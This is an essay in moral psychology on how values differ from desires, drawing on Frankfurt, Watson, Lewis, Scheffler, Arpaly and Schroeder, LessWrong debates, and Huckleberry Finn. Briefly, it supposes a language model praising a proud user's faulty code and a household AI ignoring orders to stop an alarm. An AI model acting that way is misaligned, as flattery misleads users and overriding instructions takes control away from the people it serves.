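# The difference between values and desires, and what counts as evidence of values

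## The question and the terms it uses

People commonly say that they value some things and merely want others, and most of them agree about which is which in many cases. The distinction belongs to moral psychology, the part of philosophy that deals with motivation and character, and it has recently come up in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that serve human aims. Philosophers and alignment researchers disagree about what separates a value from a desire, and some doubt that anything does.

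An example from the comments on John Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025), on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates much of the disagreement. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had defined human values in terms of how the brain accounts for its own rewards. Steven Byrnes, who approaches alignment from neuroscience, objected that this definition picks out what people ordinarily call desires. He described someone still in bed after the alarm has gone off. The pillow is soft, but staying there will probably mean missing the train and walking to work in cold rain. Byrnes bets that this person, if asked at that moment, would say that staying in bed doesn't accord with their values. Yet they don't stay by accident, so they must have some desire to.

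Wentworth first answered the objection by saying that desires tend to be short-sighted, while values are longer-term or "deeper". This fits the bed example, where the comfort lasts minutes and the consequences last all day, but time horizon is an unreliable rule of thumb for telling the two apart. Byrnes pointed out that someone can very much desire to be a father one day, perhaps decades from now, and that people both desire and value peace and justice. Values can also concern the present, since someone who values honesty may have to act on it in their next sentence. Wentworth did mean more by "deeper" than "later". On his full account, values are what the brain takes to lie behind its rewards.

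Another commenter doubted that the case involves a desire at odds with a value. They saw a conflict between two values, comfort and getting to work on time, with getting up as the resolution the person prefers. The commenter suggested that if the pillow were replaced with a wooden log, the person would find the idea of doing something about it quite motivating, even on reflection. Byrnes replied that any conflict of values here was resolved long ago in favour of getting up, "and yet, they're still horizontal". He added that, in ordinary speech, "I want to act in accordance with my values" is not a tautology and "I don't always act in accordance with my values" is not a contradiction. The commenter took such sentences to mean that people don't always endorse the way their value conflicts resolve.

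The translation works, but it still uses the word "endorse", because even someone who calls both sides of the conflict values needs some way to mark the side that the person approves of. The commenter's warning about the answer given from bed is more convincing. People like to look good to whoever is asking, they deceive themselves, and many are poor at introspection. Byrnes's "no" is also a prediction about what someone would say, though a very plausible one.

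### Desire, value, preference and endorsement

A desire is a state that inclines someone towards something, whether or not they approve of the inclination. This definition is deliberately minimal because philosophers disagree about what the state consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other theories explain desire mainly in terms of pleasure, attention that keeps returning to reasons for having the thing, or the thing's role in learning from reward. Under any of these theories, the person in bed most likely desires to stay there.

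Another theory holds that to desire something is to believe it is good. This theory has trouble explaining how someone who thinks staying in bed is a bad idea could still want to stay. The philosophers Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem by treating a desire as an appearance of goodness rather than a belief, so staying in bed can seem good to someone who believes they ought to be up.

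A desire can also be active without determining what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gets up and makes breakfast while still thinking longingly of bed. So one person may get up and another stay in bed even though both want to stay.

A value is harder to define without taking sides. A person's values are what they care about, in whatever sense of caring goes beyond mere desire, and the competing accounts disagree about what that sense is. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes someone who cares about another person as acting for that person's welfare for its own sake, paying attention to how they are doing, and feeling fear when they are in danger and relief when the danger passes. Caring in this way involves much more than wanting tea does. But according to the encyclopedia, Jaworska's description could be read as picking out a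 special class of desires, so the word "care" does not by itself put values outside desire.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person can show by choosing or by stating it. Preferences follow easily from desires of different strengths. For example, someone who strongly desires their father's health and weakly desires clean laundry prefers the health to the laundry. Inferring what a person wants from their choices is less reliable. In a 1971 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between two bets, each worth about $4 on average. When the same people bid for each bet, many bid more for the one they had not chosen. If switching from choosing to bidding can reverse a ranking, people may not have a stable ranking, at least between options this close in value.

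In the bed case, the person's choice shows a preference for staying in bed, while their statement, if sincere, shows a preference for getting up. Both kinds of preference are useful proxies for values, but Wentworth's post treats neither as identical to them. A person can misstate their values and fail to act on them.

Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of their own desires. Psychologists call a desire ego-syntonic when the person accepts it as their own, and ego-dystonic when they experience it as alien and unwanted. Byrnes gives addictions as an example of ego-dystonic desires. The wish to stay in bed falls somewhere in between. Few people experience it as alien, and most don't object to liking soft pillows in general, but a person with a train to catch disapproves of staying in bed for the pillow that morning. So it matters whether the person approves of a liking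 in general or of the desire as it operates on a given occasion. The wooden log example is relevant only to the general liking.

Reward is the signal from which a brain or a trained AI system learns what to pursue. Rewards help produce desires, which are states of the person rather than signals. Inferring values from either rewards or desires requires a theory.

### Three things "your values" can mean

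"What are your values?" can be a question about what moves someone, what they approve of, or what is in fact good, as far as they can tell. The person in bed is moved at that moment by warmth and comfort, but approves of getting up. Neither may be what is good, since they might be coming down with flu and ought to sleep, or the job might be ruining their life.

Wentworth's later post *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) shows how easily discussion shifts between these meanings. It tells readers to look for their values by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy", meaning that they produce yearning. A commenter replied that "What do you value?" is about what a person finds desirable, while "What are your values?" is about something like ethical principles. The commenter gave the example of buying groceries for a sick friend and leaving them on the doorstep. Helping sick friends is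 a value that the commenter holds and endorses, but the thought of the errand is mostly annoying and produces no yearning at all. Saying that helping sick friends is therefore not a value would depart somewhat from the word's usual meaning.

A person can also approve of something that isn't good. Another commenter on the same post remarked that most societies in history thought wars of conquest glorious. A conqueror in such a society could want to fight and approve of wanting to, and the war would still be wrong. Moral realists hold that its wrongness is independent of what anyone feels or thinks, and anti-realists deny that independence. We can leave that dispute open and still distinguish "he approves of it" from "it is good". Both claims also differ from claims about what Wentworth's post calls "Goodness", with a capital letter, which is the body of messages that people spread about what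 others should value.

The forum post *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"* recommends that writers specify whether they mean the preferences people have now, the preferences they would have after reflecting, or moral goodness. The phrase "value claim" needs the same care because it can mean a claim that something is good, bad or worth pursuing, such as "Punctuality is worth some discomfort", or a claim that somebody values something, such as "She values punctuality". The second example can be true even if punctuality is worth nothing.

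### What a helpful machine would have to know

The conflict between wanting to stay in bed and wanting to get up is a design problem for someone building an AI to serve human values. Suppose the AI runs the household, including the alarm. It could serve the wish to stay by silencing the alarm and perhaps sending an apology to the office, or it could serve the wish to get up by keeping the alarm ringing, raising the blinds and ignoring orders to stop. It cannot do both, and an instruction to "follow the user's values" settles the matter only once somebody has said what values are. Byrnes said in the exchange with Wentworth that it is unclear what a value-aligned AI should do if a course of action appeals to a person when they think of it one way and repels them when they think of it another way. He added that this happens all the time, for instance when people decide what to eat.

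Even if we call the wish to get up the true value, the other wish may still matter. Wentworth holds that satisfying desires is itself a value, other things being equal, so even on his view the AI should give the comfort some weight. A capable enough AI could also remove the sleepiness. Byrnes bases a separate test on this option, asking whether a person would accept having a desire deleted instead of satisfied.

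The difficulty also affects the goal of alignment. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that talk of alignment is incoherent without at least a preliminary definition of human values. Wentworth's post illustrates the problem with a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order. The goal makes sense only because hens form a roughly linear order, in which a hen pecks those below her and not those above. If the pecking ran in circles, there would be no third place. Likewise, if nothing in people even roughly matches the word "values", then "align the AI with human values" does not yet describe a task. A rough match would be enough, as it is with the hens. Wentworth also thinks that examples usually work better than definitions for ordinary words, so he does not expect a formula to settle every case.

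### Statements, judgements and behaviour

One can find out what people value by listening to them or watching them, and their statements can be more or less general. Suppose Anna's sister is about to put her savings into a café and shows Anna the business plan. Anna reads it and thinks the café will fail within a year.

Anna has often said "I value honesty". This is a broad value statement, meaning a general statement of what one values. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* points out that people may have entirely different conceptions of a word such as "freedom", and that the word carries no information about how or when it applies. Anna may similarly mean that she tells no lies, or that she volunteers unwelcome truths, and these lead to different conversations about the café.

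"I should tell my sister the truth about this" is a narrow value claim, a judgement about a particular kind of case. It does not follow from the broad statement, since Anna could value honesty and still judge that she should keep quiet, for example because the lease is already signed and her sister is only asking for encouragement.

Object-level behaviour is what a person or system does in a situation, as opposed to what it says about its values. Suppose Anna has judged that she should tell the truth, but then hands back the plan and says it looks wonderful. Perhaps she values honesty but acted on a stronger desire to avoid a scene. Perhaps she values both honesty and kindness, and put kindness first. Or perhaps she never valued honesty much and enjoyed saying that she did. Her behaviour fits all three explanations. Telling the truth would have been ambiguous too, since people sometimes tell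 hard truths out of spite.

A language model can produce the same sort of mismatch. When asked about its values, it may answer that it values honesty. When given a description of a programmer with faulty code, it may answer that an assistant should point out the fault. But when a user who is plainly proud of their faulty code shows it to the model, the model may praise the code. Which of these outputs is the best evidence of what the model values, if it values anything, depends partly on what a value is.

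### Four accounts

The oldest of four accounts draws on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and David Lewis. It holds that a person values what they want to want, so a value is a desire the person endorses. Byrnes offers a psychological version in which a value motivates a person because they are attracted both to the thing itself and to the idea of themselves doing it. Others hold that values are whatever moves a person to act, so the person in bed has two values, one of which is currently stronger. Wentworth holds that values are what the brain infers to explain the rewards it receives, and that a person can be wrong about them much as they can be about anything else they infer.

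## Values as what a person endorses

If a value is a desire that the person endorses, we still need to know what endorsement is. It could be a further desire, a judgement about what is worth doing, a standing policy, or some mixture of belief and emotion, and each view has defenders. Much of the debate has been about addicts, because an addict can want a drug very strongly and still reject that desire.

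### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have desires and that some seem to deliberate, but that only humans seem to want their own motives to be different.

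Frankfurt's main example compares two addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to it. One of them hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this last want a second-order volition, meaning a desire for a particular first-order desire to move him to act. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same two desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He has no stake in the conflict between them and so cannot lose it, while the unwilling addict loses every time he takes the drug. Because the unwilling addict has sided with his desire to refrain, he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, even though the craving is literally his.

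Unwilling addicts exist in real life as well as in philosophers' examples. In *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, Owen Flanagan writes from experience that he wanted not to use, and sincerely said so to himself, to the people he loved and to mental health professionals, but repeatedly used anyway.

Frankfurt's idea can be turned into an account of valuing: a person values something when they desire it and also have a second-order volition, which means they want that desire to govern what they do. The unwilling addict then values staying clean but merely desires the drug. Frankfurt himself was trying to explain freedom and what makes someone a person. According to Sayre-McCord and Smith's *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (2014), he later argued that his idea cannot explain what valuing is. His 1971 paper already gave a reason for caution, noting that second-order volitions are evaluations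 only in the sense that they are preferences, and that someone may form them capriciously. A person who wants, on a whim, for their spite to govern what they do today has a second-order volition in favour of spite, but few of us would list spite among their values.

David Lewis equated valuing something with desiring to desire it, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Frankfurt. This condition is weaker than Frankfurt's, because the person need not want the desire to move them to act, or even have the desire yet. On Lewis's account, someone who has lost interest in an old friend, and wishes they still wanted to phone, values the friendship. That seems right, but Frankfurt's version has trouble with this case, since nobody can coherently want a desire they lack to move them to act.

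The weaker condition also counts as values some things that nobody would call values. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to feel a real desire for the drug, but he plainly doesn't value it. He has no wish to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. One could repair Lewis's formula by counting only desires that a person wants to have for their own sake, since the physician wants the craving as a means to better treatment. But this repair might not exclude someone who is simply curious about what craving is like.

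In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999), Lewis uses his account of valuing to define a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This makes facts about value depend on facts about our psychology, and Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's label for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". But Lewis denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. What a person values depends on what they now desire to desire, while what is a value depends on what we would desire to desire under those conditions, so a person can value something that isn't a value.

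That gap matters when a person's second-order desires are mistaken. The LessWrong post *Wanting to Want* describes Larry, who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his neighbour Ted, finds the attraction repulsive when he notices it, and desperately wants not to have it. Larry's desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, yet most readers will side with the attraction. One participant in the discussion suggested that Larry really has a desire to do the right thing and a false belief about what that is, rather than a second-order desire not to be gay, and that the conflict would disappear if he lost the belief. If this is correct, a belief about what is good produces the higher desire.

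### Judging that something is worth doing

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argues that to value something is, at least in part, to think it good, and that people can desire things they don't think good at all. He took the idea from Plato, who held that reason is itself a source of motivation. David Hume, by contrast, held that reason only helps people work out what is true and how to get what they already want.

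Watson explains the difference with the standard model of rational choice. An agent gives each possible outcome *s* an initial value V(*s*), and then scores each action *a* by weighting those values by how likely the outcomes are if the agent does *a*:

D(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*)

The agent chooses the option with the highest score. On Hume's picture, reason only supplies the probabilities and calculates the sum, while on Plato's it also sets V.

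Suppose a squash player is losing humiliatingly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He wants to do it even though he places no positive value on the injury, not even a small one outweighed by the opponent's suffering and his own likely arrest. Watson concedes that such cases may be rare. More often, a person values what they want, but wants it out of proportion to how much they value it. Staying in bed on a workday morning is usually like this, because the warmth is worth something to them.

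Watson generalises the point by distinguishing two systems. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations which, together with their factual beliefs and estimates of probability, yield judgements of the form "all things considered, the thing for me to do here is this". Their motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move them to act. The two overlap a great deal but need not coincide. The unwilling addict's valuational system leads him to judge that he should leave the drug alone, while his motivational system includes a craving that persists whatever he judges.

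For Watson, whether a want is a value depends on where it comes from, and we can't tell that from what the person wants. For example, someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they think they need the nourishment, or because eating is pleasant.

Watson thinks appetites can contribute to what people value. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules put an end to both hunger and meals. But when someone sees nothing good in what they desire, Watson thinks the desire gives them at most a reason to get rid of it, which they could do equally well by satisfying it, taking a tranquilliser or having a cold shower. Byrnes's removal test relies on much the same idea.

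Watson counts as a person's values the ends and principles that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have an articulate plan of life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. The cool moment matters because a desire can colour judgement while it lasts, so not every judgement a person makes expresses their values. At seven in the morning, someone who wants to stay in bed may sincerely conclude that missing the train and walking will do them good, even though they would have disagreed the night before and will disagree again by noon.

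Watson also admits that his distinction is hard to draw from behaviour. He thinks that valuing something involves wanting it in the right circumstances, and that wanting something involves being disposed to try to get it, so both values and mere desires can lead a person to try to get something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon raise a related objection to theories that define desire as a disposition to act. They argue that judging something good can also lead a person to act, without any earlier desire, but is a very different state from desire, so the resulting action isn't enough to distinguish the two. Philosophers who reduce valuing to desire deny that there is a deep difference between them.

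### The regress objection

Watson's paper also contains the best-known objection to Frankfurt. Suppose the unwilling addict wants his wish to refrain to prevail, but he also admires people who live for sensation and partly wants the craving to prevail. He now has two conflicting second-order desires. We could look for a third-order desire that favours one of them, but third-order desires can conflict too, as can those of every higher order. Watson argues that because higher-order desires are still desires, adding them only increases the number of competing desires and doesn't explain why any one of them is more the person's own than the others.

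Frankfurt had anticipated this. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense or fatigue stops someone from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed a still higher one. But he thought a person could end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, by making a decisive commitment. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be motivated by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly dismiss the question of whether he also wants to want this, because he has already decided that no further question remains.

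Watson finds this reply either arbitrary or self-defeating. If "decisive" just means that the person refuses to consider desires of any higher order, it doesn't explain why the stopping point has authority. If the commitment itself supplies the authority, the higher-order desire is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do. They first judge what is most worth doing, and that judgement produces the second-order volition, which is wanting to act on the corresponding desire.

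Frankfurt largely accepted the criticism. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later called his own talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure". Frankfurt tried appealing to decision, and then to satisfaction. In the version that Sayre-McCord and Smith describe, a person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if they have no still higher-order aversion to it. Peeters judges that the later attempts stop the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

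Explaining valuing in terms of satisfaction raises a similar difficulty. An addict worn out by years of struggle may stop objecting to his craving. No higher-order desire then opposes his desire to take the drug, but he has given up rather than come to value the drug. A desire can go unopposed because the person endorses it, is tired, or has never thought about it, and satisfaction doesn't distinguish between these cases.

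Watson has a better answer to the parallel question about judgement. Asked why a person's evaluations should count as their own position any more than their cravings do, he replies that nobody can coherently reject all of their evaluations at once. For example, I can reject my ambition only by appealing to something else I care about, such as my family or my peace of mind. If I rejected all my evaluations, I would have no standpoint from which to reject them. This is a good argument that some of a person's evaluations must be their own, but it doesn't show that the verdict they reach on a given occasion is always their own position.

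Sayre-McCord and Smith object to the hierarchy on different grounds. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to get drunk, while that desire remains a central part of who she is, and she would be disingenuous to deny it. They propose that a desire is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it remains stable under new experience, information and reflection in a way that makes it characteristic of her. They allow that Frankfurt may still have described what people willingly own. Their objection therefore challenges the common inference from "she doesn't endorse it" to "it isn't really her", but not the weaker claim that she doesn't value getting drunk.

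### Policies and emotions

Michael Bratman tries to keep the advantage of Watson's view without relying on judgements of worth. As Sayre-McCord and Smith present his view, a desire counts as a person's own when they have a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason. Bratman extends the idea to valuing. The unwilling addict might have a policy of counting his wish to stay clean, but not his craving, as a reason when he decides where to spend the evening. Under that policy, he doesn't treat the chance to satisfy his craving as a reason to walk past his dealer's corner. He can have this policy and still break it that evening.

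Such a policy has authority because it organises a person's thought and action over months and years, so that what they decide in March still guides them in June. This is a more promising answer to the regress than a higher order of desire, because the policy's authority doesn't depend on there being nothing above it.

Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy of treating a desire as a reason can make the desire the person's own without a judgement behind it. If someone could have this policy while believing that the desire provides no reason, they suspect that the policy would be a kind of pretence and wouldn't make the desire the person's own in any important sense. If that combination is impossible, then having the policy probably amounts to believing that the desire provides a reason, and Bratman has returned to Watson's view.

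This leaves out people who have no settled belief either way. Suppose a student thinks that medicine and music would be equally good lives for her, and chooses music. From then on, she gives weight in her decisions to a good music teacher in another city, as she would have to a place at medical school if she had chosen medicine. She may have no opinion about whether her choice gave her new reasons. It is still natural to say that she values music, and her commitment explains this better than any judgment she made before choosing.

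Samuel Scheffler, in an account published in 2010, requires several things together. He is concerned with noninstrumental valuing, which Levi Tenen, in *The Journal of Ethics*, explains as valuing something for its own sake and not for the sake of other things. On Scheffler's account, a person who values something in this way

- believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
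- is disposed to experience those emotions as merited;
- is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

The unwilling addict meets all four conditions for valuing his recovery. He believes it is good. He is proud after a month without the drug, afraid before a party and ashamed after a relapse, and he thinks the shame is deserved. When he hears that there will be drugs at the party, he takes this as a reason to stay home. He may also panic when he runs out of the drug, but he doesn't think the drug is worthy or experience the panic as a fitting response to losing something good. If strong feeling were enough, the drug would count among his values, and the condition about merit helps to exclude it.

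Critics have mainly attacked the requirement of belief. A woman might keep her late father's broken watch and grieve if she lost it, yet readily agree that it is worthless. She seems to value it. A defender of Scheffler can answer that she does believe it is worth keeping, at least for her. That is plausible, but if such a modest belief is enough, the requirement excludes much less than it first seemed to.

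Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes a similar account in which people who value something typically believe it is good, but need not. A value begins with a stable attitude in favour of something for its own sake, such as loving, liking or esteeming it. The person must also identify with that attitude, which means being disposed to regard it as representing who they are and who they want to be. It must shape their emotions and deliberation, and they must be disposed to take it as justifying what they do. Raibley adds that the person must be adequately informed, so someone ignorant of a thing's true nature does not really value it. This goes further than Lewis, who uses ideal conditions to settle what is a value, not what a person values now.

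### Failing to act on a value

Weakness of will is doing one thing while judging that another would be better, as when someone stays in bed after concluding that they ought to get up for work. All of these philosophers can say that this person values getting to work on time. For Frankfurt, the person acts on a desire other than the one they want to act on. For Watson, the person's motivational system conflicts with their valuational system. On Lewis's formula, the person wants to want to get up, but this may not produce a strong enough desire to do so. Bratman can say that the person has broken a policy, and Scheffler can point to their annoyance with themselves and their sense that they deserve it.

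These accounts agree that a person can have a value and fail to act on it, but only up to a point. Watson says that if someone never felt inclined to act on a supposed evaluation, even in suitable circumstances, this would count against their having it. Raibley requires a person's values to guide what they do, and excludes things that are important to them only notionally. Neither specifies how much inclination or guidance is enough. Still, a requirement of some inclination is easier to meet than a requirement of success. Flanagan kept using, but he also told professionals that he wanted to stop, which someone with no inclination to stop would have had less reason to do.

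These accounts are less helpful in separating weakness of will from compulsion, and Watson acknowledges in a footnote that his distinction does not separate them. The sleeper and the unwilling addict both act against their judgment, yet most people think the sleeper could have got up and are less sure the addict could have refrained. Watson thinks explaining this difference would require a careful look at what we mean by the strength of a desire. This is not a serious gap in an account of valuing, because the two cases differ in how much control the person has, and both people can value what they fail to do.

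### Embracing what one does not judge best

Sometimes people act against their own judgement and don't mind. Watson admits this in a later passage, quoted in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, where he says that a person can embrace a course of action because it is fun or thrilling, even if they don't think it is best.

A woman spends her free weekends climbing. If a friend asks her in a calm moment, she says it would be best to spend them visiting her father, who is lonely. She goes climbing anyway, without reluctance and without wishing she were different. In terms of Watson's original two systems, she is like the addict, because what moves her is not what she judges best. But she loves what she does, unlike the addict, who hates it. Frankfurt and Bratman describe her better. She wants her love of climbing to move her, and she has a settled policy of giving it weight.

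The admission weakens Watson's view of where a person stands more than his view of valuing. The climber presumably thinks that climbing is worth something, and Watson had always allowed that people value things they rank below other things. She can value climbing, value her father's company more, and still wholeheartedly choose the climbing. But Watson has to give up the idea that a person always identifies with their judgment about what is best.

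A harder case for him is someone who embraces something they consider worthless. Suppose a man has kept up a feud with his neighbour over a hedge for ten years. He says it is pointless and that nobody should live like this, but he enjoys every round and has no wish to stop. He endorses his desire to continue, at least in Frankfurt's sense, and he plans his weekends around it. Yet it would be odd to call the feud one of his values. Unlike the woman who thinks the watch is worth keeping, he doesn't think the feud is worth continuing. If this contrast is right, valuing requires some belief in a thing's worth, though a much weaker one than the belief that it is best.

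### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck's moral judgement is worse than the motives he acts on. He is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. He meets two armed men who are hunting for runaways, but when they ask about the man on his raft, he can't bring himself to give Jim up. He tells them that the man is white, and afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do right.

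In the canoe, Huck wants to protect Jim out of friendship, but he also wants to do what he takes to be his duty, and he wants to act on that second desire. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, with the desire to protect Jim in place of the desire for the drug. Applied strictly, Frankfurt's idea therefore implies that Huck values turning Jim in and merely desires to protect him. Lewis's formula gives a similar result. Lewis could add that Jim's freedom is still a value if we would value it under ideal conditions, but that is a claim about us and Jim's freedom, and it doesn't change what Huck values in the canoe.

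Watson denies that everything people learn to call right or wrong belongs to their values, but this doesn't exclude Huck's judgement. Watson describes someone who was brought up to always avoid divorce and still feels an aversion to it, while seeing no justification for staying married. The aversion comes with guilt and moral language, but it rests only on habit, so Watson does not count it as valuing. Huck's conscience also comes from his upbringing, but he still agrees with it. He thinks the matter over as honestly as he can and concludes that he is wicked. His guilt fits Byrnes's suggestion that endorsement comes from imagined approval, since he pictures what people at home would think of him, but the judgement is still his even if it came from there.

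Scheffler's account gives a more believable description, because it applies to valuing a person as well as to valuing an action. Huck thinks Jim is good, misses him, fears for him and is ashamed of having played a cruel trick on him. He also treats Jim's kindness as a reason for action. So he plausibly values Jim, even in the canoe. He also meets the conditions for valuing obedience to the rules he grew up with, since he feels guilty about breaking them and thinks the guilt is deserved. On this description, Huck has two conflicting values and acts on the better one. The weakness of the description is that it leaves open which of the two he values more. The answer also changes if we ask whether he values *helping Jim escape*, because he thinks doing so is wrong and therefore seems not to meet the requirement of believing that what he values is good.

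Later in the book, Huck writes a letter that would give Jim away. Before sending it, he remembers how Jim has looked after him, and he tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it. He then resolves to steal Jim out of slavery again. He still thinks that helping Jim is wrong, but he no longer wants that belief to decide what he does. Frankfurt and Bratman can explain this change, because Huck has taken Jim's side and made a plan that will guide his actions. If valuing an action required judging it to be best, Huck's values would not have changed when he tore up the letter, which is hard to believe.

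The canoe scene remains harder, because Huck has not yet taken Jim's side. One possible reading is that he has bad values and a good heart at that point. This is consistent and allows for the fact that people can value bad things, as conquerors did. Another is that his steady concern for Jim was already a value, though he had not recognised it as one. In that case, a person can value something without endorsing their desire for it, and the emotions and perceived reasons in Scheffler's account matter more than Frankfurt's higher-order desires. Someone who thinks that values are whatever moves a person to act will see no puzzle in the scene, since Huck lied to protect Jim.

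## Values as whatever moves a person to act

Some philosophers and alignment researchers think a value need not be anything more than a motive, which would make Huck's lie easy to classify. On the simplest version of their view, a person's values are whatever moves them to act, so Huck valued protecting Jim. People may reserve the word "value" for motives they are proud of, but on this view those motives are the same kind of thing as the rest.

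### The Humean argument

The main argument for this view is named after Hume. A value must at least sometimes be able to move the person who has it, as Watson and Raibley agree. Only desires can move people to act, while beliefs guide how they pursue what they desire. So every value either is a desire or contains one.

The claim that only desires motivate rests on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a belief is like a statement, which is true if it matches the world, while a desire is like an order, which is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. If Anna believes the kettle is full and finds it empty, she should change her belief, but if she wants it full, she fills it. Humeans conclude that a belief can't move anyone to act by itself. For example, someone who knows that the train leaves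 at eight won't get out of bed for it unless they want to catch it.

The belief that something is *good* looks like an exception, and some philosophers have proposed states with both directions of fit, which they call "besires". David Lewis produced a formal argument against one precise version of this idea, on which a rational person wants something exactly as much as they are confident that it is good. Let A be the proposition that Ben phones an old friend and G the proposition that his phoning would be good, and treat goodness as all or nothing. The thesis is then

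V(A) = P(G)

where V(A) is how much Ben wants A to be true and P(G) is how probable he thinks G is. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is the same kind of weighted average as Watson's score for an action, taken on the assumption that A is true. Learning A can't change this average, which takes A for granted already. But learning A changes the right-hand side to P(G | A). The thesis therefore requires P(G | A) = P(G), and it requires this whatever else Ben has learned.

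That is impossible. Suppose Ben first gives A and G a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. He then learns only that at least one of the two is true. The three remaining combinations now have a probability of 1/3 each. P(G) is therefore 2/3 but P(G | A) is 1/2, so the equation fails.

According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers have answered Lewis by reformulating the thesis, and others doubt that decision theory captures the right notions of desire and goodness. Even if Lewis's argument succeeds, it rules out only an exact match between desire and belief. Ben's belief that phoning would be good could still give him a desire to phone, which is closer to what Watson had in mind.

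The Humean conclusion that every value contains a desire doesn't imply that every desire is a value. Frankfurt and Lewis built their accounts entirely out of desires and still distinguished the addict's craving from his wish to stay clean. They did this with higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Anyone who denies that values and desires differ deeply has to show that higher-order desires are not importantly different from other desires.

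There is a good case for this. In the encyclopedia's example, someone wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside the window, and also wants not to act on that desire. The second desire is about the first, and the person has it because they don't want rocks thrown at their window. The person in bed likewise disapproves of their wish to stay there because they want to catch the train. In such cases, endorsing a desire seems to amount to finding that it helps satisfy one's other desires, and rejecting it to finding that it gets in their way. Lewis's account of valuing needs second-order desires that people have for their own sake, and the encyclopedia raises the question of how often anyone has one.

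### Caring without an endorsement test

If values are made of ordinary desires, those desires have to account for love and loyalty as well as simple acts like fetching tea. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder try to show that they can in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Their account centers on intrinsic desires, which are desires for something at least partly for its own sake. They don't require these desires to pass any further test, such as the person's wanting to have them. Richard Holton, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that most recent philosophers who give desire a central role count only desires that pass such a test.

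They concede that this would be unpromising if a desire were merely an impulse to act. On their theory, an intrinsic desire is a brain state that commonly causes impulses to act but also affects feelings, attention and learning. A mother who intrinsically desires her son's welfare will help him when he is ill, and she will also notice his cough before anyone else does and worry about it. A single desire therefore explains most of what Jaworska described as caring.

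Huck's case is also simple on this view. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that he has an intrinsic desire for everyone to be treated with respect, and that he deserves praise for acting on it, however he judges himself. He may also have an intrinsic desire to uphold the slave owner's property, but it isn't what moves him to lie. Holton notes that the praise depends on this reading of Huck's motive, since a boy who simply never turned in a friend would also protect one who planned murder. But even on that less flattering reading, Huck would care about Jim.

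Arpaly and Schroeder, however, hold that desiring something is having a brain whose reward system treats it as a reward, and so learns from getting it. In people and many other animals, this is the dopamine system. They think action and pleasure are common effects of a desire but not essential to it, so they do not identify desire with whatever moves a person.

This helps them account for addiction, though perhaps not fully. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing when a desire for food would have levelled off. On a theory that doesn't require people to endorse what they value, the addict seems to care about the drug more than almost anything else. Most people resist this conclusion. In an example from the book, a parent leaves small children in a freezing car overnight in order to take cocaine. We blame this parent severely, but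 probably a little less than one who did the same to watch a football match.

Arpaly and Schroeder answer that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks. They argue that habit drives much of the behaviour, and that disappointed expectations of reward produce cravings out of proportion to the desire. Holton finds neither point convincing. He argues that people overcome tics, which are pure habit, fairly easily once someone draws attention to them, and that cruelty is no more excusable when it has become habitual. He thinks cravings are simply what strong, unsatisfied desires feel like.

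Holton seems right about the cravings. But whether or not Arpaly and Schroeder's answer succeeds, they can avoid saying that the addict cares most about the drug only by separating how strongly someone desires a thing from how strongly it moves them. They therefore cannot also say that behaviour settles what a person values.

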